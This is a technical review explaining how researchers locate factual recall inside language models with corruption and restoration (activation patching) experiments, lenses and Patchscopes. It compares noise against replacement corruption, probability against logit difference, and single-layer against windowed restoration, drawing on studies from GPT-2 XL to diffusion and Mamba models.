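# Where language models recall facts: corruption and restoration tests, from single facts to multi-hop questions whose subject is not named

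## How does a language model answer a factual prompt, and how is it tested?

In factual recall, a language model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model must get it from its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Researchers want to know where in the computation recall happens, partly because anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact in a model must decide which weights to change.

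To test how a language model recalls a fact, researchers usually damage part of the prompt or of the model's internal activity, then restore selected pieces and check whether the right answer returns. The best-known version of this method is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which uses prompts that name their subject. Many questions don't name their subject. For example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" concerns John Lennon but never mentions his name, which makes it much less obvious what to damage and what to restore.

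### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) arranges the hidden states in a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Its test model, Gemma-3-4B-it, has 34 layers, so a ten-token prompt fills 340 cells, each holding a vector of 2,560 numbers.

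Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it:

h(layer) = h(layer before) + attention + MLP

The attention term is a weighted mix of information from several token positions. The MLP term comes from the MLP layer, a small two-step network inside each transformer layer: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this for each position separately, and no other position enters the calculation. Attention is therefore the only operation that carries information from one token position to another, as *Sightline* (2026) points out in its analysis of data flow in language models. (Some hybrid models also contain state-space layers, which move information across positions too.)

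Attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones, because training a model to predict the next token would be useless if the model could already see that token. A change to one hidden state can therefore affect only hidden states in higher layers, at the same position or later positions.

Each layer adds to the hidden state without overwriting it, so a hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added at that position so far. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. The model's prediction comes from a single cell, the top of the last column, so anything an earlier word contributes to the answer must reach that column through attention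 at some layer.

### Facts as triples, and a running example

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should produce the object. A two-hop question chains two facts, so that the object of the first is the subject of the second. For example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" joins (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) to (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). This question comes from *Hopping Too Late* by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), who built 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each relation as a function, so the example becomes spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono.

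| Term | In the example |
|---|---|
| Named subject | Imagine |
| Bridge entity, or implicit subject | John Lennon, whom the prompt does not name |
| Answer | Yoko Ono |
| Description token | "Imagine", the last token of "the performer of Imagine" |
| Last token | "is", from which the model predicts the answer |

In this wording, the description token is also the last token of the named subject, but only because of the word order. In "Imagine's performer", the description would end on "performer", so the two would be different tokens.

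"Spouse" and "performer" both come before "Imagine", so under the forward-only rule their hidden states cannot depend on the song. The model can first represent Lennon in the column above "Imagine", and after that only in the column above "is", so it must compute both hops within those two columns.

### Probability, logit and logit difference

To make its prediction, the model multiplies the top hidden state of the last column by its output vocabulary matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities sum to one.

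Suppose only three first names could follow the running example. Yoko has a logit of 3, Cynthia (Lennon's first wife) has 2, and Linda has 1. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%, and the logit difference between Yoko and Cynthia is 3 − 2 = 1. If damage to the model lowers Yoko's logit to 1, her probability falls to 21% and the logit difference falls to −1. A repair that adds 2 to her logit then raises her probability by about 45 percentage points. If the damage had instead lowered her logit to −4, the same repair would have raised her probability only from 0.2% to 1.3%. Both repairs raise the logit difference by 2.

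Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference most among the common measures because transformer components work by adding to the hidden state. Such an addition translates almost directly into an addition to the logits, whereas its effect on probability depends on what the probability was before. However, logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that merely breaks the model can look as if it restored the right answer. Checking the two logits separately as well helps catch this error.

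### Two directions of patching

Patching means replacing a state in one run of the model with a state from another run, usually from the same layer and position. In the clean run, the model processes an intact prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and answers "Rome". In the corrupted run, the researcher either swaps the prompt's key tokens ("The Louvre is in") or adds random noise to their vectors. States can be copied from the clean run into the corrupted run or from the corrupted run into the clean one.

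A restoration test copies a hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted one. The researcher runs the intact prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the corrupted prompt, replaces one hidden state with its clean counterpart, and lets the model recompute everything downstream. The score is P(answer in the corrupted run with one clean state) − P(answer in the corrupted run). In the Colosseum and Louvre example, the test measures whether "Rome" becomes more likely even though the prompt still says "Louvre". Repeating this for every cell of the grid produces a map of the states that restore the answer. The same procedure works on smaller components, such as the output of a single MLP layer. It is also called denoising or causal tracing.

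A corruption test, also known as noising, replaces one hidden state in the clean run with its counterpart from the corrupted run. The model would normally answer "Rome", and the researcher checks whether that answer disappears. Liu and colleagues score this as P(answer in the clean run) − P(answer in the clean run with one corrupted state), so a larger score means a larger drop in the answer's probability. A restoration test checks whether a state is enough to bring the answer back, while a corruption test checks whether the clean run depends on it, and the two can identify different states as important in the same model.

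### Reading a hidden state: the logit lens and Patchscopes

Patching gives a number for each state but does not show what the state contains. Researchers try to find that out by translating the vector into words.

The logit lens does this with the model's own last step. The researcher takes a hidden state from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, applies the final normalization and the output vocabulary matrix, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting every later layer's contribution to zero. If "Yoko" tops the list at layer 25 of the last column, the answer is readable there.

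The logit lens can mislead because middle layers need not encode information in the format that the output matrix decodes. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. Their tuned lens corrects part of the mismatch with a learned conversion for each layer. Both lenses also return single tokens, which may not be enough to identify a person, as when "John" stands for John Lennon.

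Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced, lets the model describe the state in its own words. It works as follows:

1. Run the prompt under study and record the hidden state of interest, for instance the one above "Imagine" at layer 8.
2. Prepare a second prompt that invites a description. Biran and colleagues use three worked examples (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each followed by a short definition) and end the prompt with a placeholder, "x".
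3. Run the second prompt, and at a chosen layer replace the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it produces "John Lennon" and a line about an English musician, the bridge entity was decodable from the recorded state.

A researcher can also convert the recorded vector before inserting it, to read one model's states with another model. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector is inserted unchanged at the final layer. An example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues shows the gain in detail. They recorded the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the model Vicuna 13B. The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the vector from either of the first two layers, a royal title from layer 4, and Diana herself from layer 6.

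Patchscopes readings can also mislead. The layers that run after the insertion can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn. Those layers might turn a state that held only the song and the word "performer" into "John Lennon". Liu and colleagues filter their readings because text generated from shallow layers is noisy and can include a relevant name by chance. Biran and colleagues inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations per insertion, and counted the state as encoding the bridge entity if any continuation contained its name. This standard is generous, since one hit in 96 attempts is enough in a 32-layer model.

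### Readable is not the same as used

Both tools show what information someone can extract from a hidden state, but they do not show that the model uses it, and later layers may ignore it. Barez and colleagues write that decoded tokens are "at most information recoverable from the activation".

Zahedi and colleagues demonstrated the gap with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", whose bridge entity is Texas. They used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that estimates how a hidden state typically influences later output. With it they could read "Texas" from the hidden states at "Dallas" and, from layer 23 on, at the last token. They then edited the hidden states, replacing the component for the correct U.S. state with one for another, such as California. Editing at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities.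 Editing at the last token did so in at most 8%, and for Dallas the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". Copying the last token's entire hidden state from a run about Oakland did change the answer from layer 25 on, so the model used that hidden state, but it did not compute the capital from the "Texas" that the lens could read there.

A model can also use information that the lens reads poorly. On prompts that call for a word's opposite, copying the word's hidden state from another prompt changed the answer in 80% of cases, although in an early layer the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position. These results all come from one small model and one prompt format per task, so they show that readability and use don't always go together, but not how often they differ.

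### Three meanings of "where a fact is"

A claim that a fact is "at" some layer can mean that the fact becomes readable there. Such a claim is about what a hidden state contains, and the evidence for it comes from a lens or Patchscopes.

It can also mean that the computation depends on that place, so that changing the hidden state there changes the answer. Patching provides evidence of this dependence. Even at a single position, information may become available at one layer and start to control the output at another. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) distinguishes these layers at the last token and finds that the relation starts to control the output in the middle layers, and the particular entity only in late ones.

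Or it can mean that particular weights hold the fact. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt, whereas weights persist, so a map of hidden states can't by itself show which weights hold the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this hypothesis separately, by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer and checking whether the model's answers changed accordingly. Even a successful rewrite may not change every answer that depends on the fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained new facts into the weights of several models and found that the models could state a new fact correctly and still answer two-hop questions from the old one.

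## How does restoring a corrupted subject locate a single fact?

Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing to find the hidden states that carry a fact from the subject's name to the answer. In this restoration test, they damage only the name.

### Three runs of one prompt

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the runs are as follows:

1. Clean run: the model processes the intact prompt and predicts "Seattle".
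2. Corrupted run: the researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The other words stay intact. The model now knows that the question is about a downtown, but has lost much of the information about which landmark is meant, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Restored run: they repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

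Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings (the starting vectors), measured over a body of text. Much weaker noise did too little damage for a repair to have a visible effect. They ran each prompt ten times, with new noise each time.

The total effect measures the damage that the noise does:

total effect = P(answer in the clean run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

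Restoration tests usually measure a state's indirect effect, which is the part of the damage from corrupting the subject that is repaired by restoring that one state to its clean value. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing the effect of a cause among the intermediate steps through which it works.

### What one hidden state restores

Meng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 statements that the model already completed correctly. The right token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

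Restoring states in two regions of the grid recovered much of this loss. One region is at the last token in the highest layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from the top of that column. The other is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, long before the model has to produce an answer. Meng and colleagues had not expected this early site, and they based their theory on it.

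| Restored component | Position | Average gain in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last token, around layer 32 | about 8 points |

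The hidden state at layer 15 therefore restores 8.7 / 18.6, or about 47%, of the lost probability. (An appendix to the same paper gives a restored probability of 15.0% for this layer, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points, or 35%.)

The 47% is a ratio of two averages, and it doesn't describe a typical fact. Suppose the noise lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 10% for one fact and from 6% to 2% for another, and a clean state recovers 20 points of the first loss and all 4 points of the second. The state recovers 25% of the loss for the first fact and 100% for the second, an average of 62.5%. But the average recovery is 12 points and the average loss is 42, a ratio of only 29%, because the first fact accounts for most of both averages. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, instead compute the recovered share for each fact and then average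 the shares. Facts whose probability barely drops can distort that average, because computing their share means dividing by a number close to zero. For one comparison, they left out every fact whose clean probability was below 10%.

The best layer also varies between prompts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the answer's probability rose to 19.5% on average, which recovered about 60% of the probability lost to corruption.

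Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The 6.6 points therefore support a region around layer 17, not any particular layer within it. Restoring a window of layers can also produce a peak where no single layer has much effect. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found this in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Windows of ten layers gave one peak in layers 0–8 and another in layers 18–25, but no MLP layer in either range accounted for more than about 3% of the lost probability when tested alone. They concluded that the late peak is a sum of many small, overlapping contributions, not a second retrieval of the fact.

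### Severing the MLP layers

A successful restoration leaves open what the restored state contained. A clean state at layer 5 might already hold "Seattle". Or it might hold only the undamaged name, from which later layers can still retrieve the city, since the model recomputes everything above the restored state. Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities by disabling the MLP layers above it:

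1. In the corrupted run, they recorded what each MLP layer adds at the last subject token.
2. They restored one clean hidden state at that token, as before.
3. In the layers above it, they held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values, so that the MLP layers could not respond to the clean state.
4. They measured the indirect effect again and compared it with the original one.

Severing the MLP layers removed the effect of restoring clean states from the lowest layers, but states from higher layers kept most of their effect. The low states therefore need the MLP layers above them to recover the answer, while the higher states already contain what those layers supply. Severing attention did not produce this contrast. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the test on the newer model Gemma-2-2B and found that the effects of severing MLP layers and severing attention differed most in layers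 3 to 10.

The severing experiment adds information about order, which a map of restored states cannot provide. Somewhere between the low and the high layers, the MLP layers process the subject in a way that is necessary for the answer. They may be retrieving facts about the subject or converting its name into a form that later layers can use, and severing alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### The localized factual association hypothesis

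From these results Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Each middle MLP layer receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject that the model memorized in training. The outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the high layers then copies the sum to the last token. This localized factual association hypothesis locates a fact by component (the MLP layers), depth (the middle) and position (the last token of the subject). They also conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, so that any of them could store any fact. They tested the hypothesis by rewriting one such layer, though later work disputes how much a successful edit shows about where a fact is stored.

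"The Space Needle" comes before "is in downtown" in the prompt, and attention cannot use later tokens, so the hidden state at the end of the name cannot depend on the words that follow. If that state supplies the city, it must also be able to supply the architect or the year of construction. Some later part of the computation has to select the property that the prompt calls for, and "copying" does not explain how.

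### How the model selects the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this selection in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They left the prompt intact and blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking indicates when the information located by causal tracing moves.

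Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45% in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject later. Information that reached the last token below the blocked layers still gets through, so these drops may understate how much the answer depends on each source.

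Geva and colleagues examined the hidden state at the last subject token with the logit lens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across many subjects, they measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's starting vectors. They call this build-up of related tokens subject enrichment. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs at that token to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while setting the attention outputs to zero instead reduced it by less than 30%. These results confirm that MLP layers matter at the last subject token, but enrichment begins in lower layers than Meng and colleagues had emphasized.

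In this account, attention does more than copy information. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector at the last token whose top-scoring word was the model's eventual answer. MLP layers did so for 31.3%. At the moment of transfer, however, the answer ranked only about 1,000th among the words readable from the subject's hidden state, so attention must have promoted it over hundreds of alternatives. Some of the knowledge this requires appears to be stored in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) had weights that map a token of the subject to the answer. This estimate is rough because it applies the weights to raw token vectors, while in a real run they act on enriched ones. It is still evidence against the view that facts are stored only in MLP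 layers.

In the combined account, MLP layers first add information about the subject at its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention extracts the matching property. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this account as the canonical picture of factual recall.

### Does the early site appear in other models?

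The site's position has held up best across models. Meng and colleagues found a similar early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Park and Jo found it in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. In the diffusion models the effect was weaker and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared only facts about which the models were equally confident. On those facts, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama's.

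The same pattern appears in Mamba, an architecture that has neither attention nor MLP layers and carries information forward through a state-space mechanism. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested 400 facts, swapping the subject for another one, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise. Restoring clean states recovered the answer at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later ones. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked the flow of information between tokens in several Mamba models and in GPT-2. In all of them, the answer depended on a direct transfer from the subject to the last token in the upper-middle layers. GPT-2 needed information from the relation in the very early layers, while the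 Mamba models needed it in the late ones.

The multilingual model XGLM is an exception. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced facts in languages including Spanish, Russian and Arabic. They found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM, even for English prompts.

### Are MLP layers always responsible?

The evidence about which components matter is more mixed. In a transformer of similar size to Mamba, MLP layers matter at the early site but not at the late one, but Sen Sharma and colleagues found no part of Mamba with this pattern. In the multilingual models, MLP layers also contribute at the late site. In XGLM and EuroLLM, they extract the answer themselves for most languages, although attention dominates in English. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many small MLP networks, and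 *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring individual networks gave different results in the two models it tested.

The strongest challenge comes from *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the restoration and severing tests on 17 models. GPT and Llama models mostly fitted the original picture. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers. But in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the most important MLP layers removed 84% of the restoration effect, while severing the most important attention layers removed only 8%. Choe and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the severing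 test, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. When they set the attention outputs to zero instead, early attention again appeared important.

Both results would make sense if early attention assembles the subject and MLP layers then look it up. The last token of a name rarely identifies anyone on its own, so attention must first bring in the earlier tokens. Once a clean state contains the assembled name, severing later attention should have little effect, but severing the MLP layers should still prevent the lookup. Park and Jo's results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this reading, since early attention contributed but the MLP layers contributed more.

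Guo and colleagues measured a similar cooperation in LLaDA. Restoring the first attention layer alone recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring MLP layers 1–8 alone recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. Attention mainly adds the wording of the relation, which the subject's tokens can take in because the model reads in both directions. The state that the MLP layers use in LLaDA therefore depends on the question as well as the subject.

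### Is there one place per fact?

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to work out a property of a subject. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they froze the subject's hidden state at one layer and reused it in every layer above. The earliest layer at which this preserved the answer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, so the models had usually finished processing the subject early.

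Next they looked for layers the model could skip. They passed Merkel's state directly from one chosen layer to the next, and gave the layers in between the corresponding states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the answer did not depend on Merkel's states in those layers. Nearly every fact required several layers, and 33% of the sets of layers found in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of facts, a second search found another, deeper set that also produced the answer.

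Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their results are evidence against assigning a fact to a single layer, but they conflict less with the original hypothesis than their wording implies, because Meng and colleagues also expected the contributions to accumulate over several layers. The test treats each layer as a unit, so it cannot separate the effects of attention from those of MLP layers. Hochman and colleagues also leave open whether a model ever uses the deeper sets in an undisturbed run.

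Finding one position may not be enough to locate a fact when the answer depends on context. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus". They copied the hidden state at the last subject token from a run with one year into a run with another. The logit of the first year's answer rose, that of the second year's answer fell, and those of other years' answers changed little. A general "year" component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the state carries information about that subject in that year.

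Niwa and colleagues also found a route that bypasses the subject. From the middle layers on, the last token attends directly to the year, and upper MLP layers use this information to favor the right answer. On most prompts, the model used both routes, and their contributions added together. Restoring the clean state at the subject can therefore shift the answer even though part of the computation happens at the last token.

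## Does the result depend on how the prompt is corrupted?

A restoration test measures how much of the damage a clean state repairs, so its result may depend on the kind of damage. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's vectors. The main alternative replaces the subject with a similar one, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". On the same model and facts, the two methods can produce quite different maps of which states restore the answer.

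Researchers can add noise to any prompt if they can identify the words that name its subject, but the right strength is hard to choose. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still complete the fact. The noisy vectors also don't correspond to any words, so the corrupted prompt has no correct answer of its own.

A replacement prompt is ordinary text with its own answer ("Rome"). It takes more work to write, because the two subjects need the same number of tokens for the positions in the two runs to line up. It also makes the test narrower. If "Joe Biden is the leader of" replaces "Angela Merkel is the leader of", the test finds components that process the two names differently but misses any that do the same thing for both, such as establishing that the answer is a country.

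### The same facts under both methods

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in a pair have equal length but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the replacement. For the noise runs, Zhang and Nanda used the original noise level of three standard deviations. With both methods, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token, then moved this window through the model.

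The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 under noise, but the peak was hardly visible under replacement, whether the effect was measured by probability or logit difference. Across windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. The effect was also more concentrated under noise in GPT-2 large.

On arithmetic problems in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that replacing the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave a peak up to four times sharper than adding noise to them. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. They do not conclude that the noise results are illusory or inflated.

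The two tests also require different things of the restored layers. After noise has obscured the landmark's name, the clean MLP outputs have to supply "Paris", whereas after replacement they have to outweigh whatever the other layers have already retrieved about the Colosseum. A lower peak under replacement could therefore mean that five layers are too few to outweigh a competing subject, even if those layers do help to recall the fact.

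### Does noise create states the model never normally reaches?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise causes part of the gap by breaking the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from a different task in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, whose mechanisms researchers had already studied in detail. The model is given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Attention heads called Name Movers copy the answer to the output, and what they do depends largely on earlier heads called S-Inhibition heads.

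On intact prompts, the Name Mover heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

A model that couldn't tell which name was repeated might also divide its attention like this, so a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition heads to their clean values. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, the logit difference recovered to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed something else that the Name Movers rely on. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although earlier work had shown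 that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it doesn't show that the same thing happens in factual recall.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that overwriting a state deletes the information it held but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the prompt as a different prompt, or receive signals so inconsistent that later layers produce states that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that damages the model's performance least. On the John and Mary task, for the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as the component's average output. Most of the damage from those two common methods was therefore due to spoofing.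 Li and Janson report that their method also identifies the components involved in factual recall better than earlier methods.

### What a replacement can miss

Replacing words avoids unnatural inputs, but the results depend heavily on which words change, because each choice traces different information through the model. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the three Name Movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most versions of the test found all three, but none found the S-Inhibition heads.

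The result also depends on how much the corrupted prompt differs from the original. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on this task, once by restoration tests and once by corruption tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. The tests give different rankings because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the size of this interaction has an upper limit, which shrinks as the clean and corrupted states get closer together.

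A close replacement thus gives more consistent results, but not necessarily more complete ones. Some heads in this circuit detect that a name occurs twice. The prompt with three unrelated names has no repeated name, so the test detects these heads. After a simple swap, one name still occurs twice, and four of these heads drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with the unrelated names.

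### Probability or logit difference?

The choice of measure affects which positions look important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs in all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the corresponding total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
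| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has by far the largest effect when the effect is measured by probability. When it is measured by logit difference, the last token's lead nearly disappears under replacement, and the middle tokens have the larger total effect under noise. This weakens the claim that recall is concentrated at the last token of the name.

The softmax function can produce such a gap on its own. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, and that in the corrupted run the logit of "Paris" is 4 below that of "Rome". The probability of "Paris" is then 1.8%. Three restorations have these effects:

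| Restored state | Change in logit difference | New probability of "Paris" | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle subject token | +2 | 11.9% | +10.1 points |
| Last subject token | +4 | 50.0% | +48.2 points |
| A component that favors "Rome" | −2 | 0.2% | −1.6 points |

The last subject token has twice the effect of the middle one by logit difference, but nearly five times the effect by probability. The third component has as large an effect as the middle token's state by logit difference, but it barely changes the probability because the probability was already close to zero.

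Zhang and Nanda found a case of this on the John and Mary task. After replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no component could lower it by more than 3 points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant −2.7 points. One of the two heads known to favor the wrong name had an effect of −2.2 points, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they measured logit difference instead.

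They recommend logit difference for this reason, and because it is unaffected by components that raise all candidate answers equally. It requires a wrong answer for comparison. A replacement prompt supplies one, but noise does not, so for their noise runs Zhang and Nanda used the answer to the paired prompt. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* takes the wrong answer from the dataset. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it compares "Virginia" with "Milan". Because Milan is not in America, a component that merely favors American places could score as well as one that recalls the state.

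### One layer or several?

Restoring several layers together can also sharpen a peak. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, as Meng and colleagues had, and compared the joint effect of restoring a window of layers with the sum of the layers' separate effects. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

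The probability scale can again account for part of this. In the example above, suppose that each of two layers raises the logit difference by 2. Restoring either layer alone adds about 10 percentage points, so the separate effects sum to about 20. Restoring both raises the logit difference by 4 and the probability by 48 points, even though neither layer affects what the other does.

However, the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger with logit difference too, so the scale can't be the whole explanation. Restoring several layers together may also have an effect that restoring each one separately does not. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise, and each of two layers adds 2 to that input. Restoring either layer alone gives an input of 2 and an output of 0. Restoring both gives an input of 4 and an output of 1, so the separate effects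 sum to 0 and the joint effect is 1. Zhang and Nanda also suggest that a restored window may block corrupted information that would otherwise pass through the layers inside it.

The joint effect can also be smaller than expected from the separate effects. On the John and Mary task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads of the known circuit and lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Corrupting all 144 heads of the model lowered it by only 3.68, because once the circuit was broken, the remaining heads shifted the output toward the wrong name.

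Testing one layer at a time is no more neutral than testing a window of layers. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time reveals little about how components interact. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they expected between two attention layers was more than ten times as visible when they patched both together. But in a direct test on one pair of connected heads, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% in the median run.

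Zhang and Nanda advise testing single layers first and using windows of layers only when the single-layer effects are small. These effects are usually small in factual recall, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses both windows and noise of three standard deviations.

### When do unnatural states mislead?

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common interventions other than adding noise and found that all of them moved hidden states away from those that ordinary inputs produce. Even combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside. In causal tracing,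 the restored vector is natural because it comes from a clean run, but the corrupted states around it may never occur alongside it in ordinary text.

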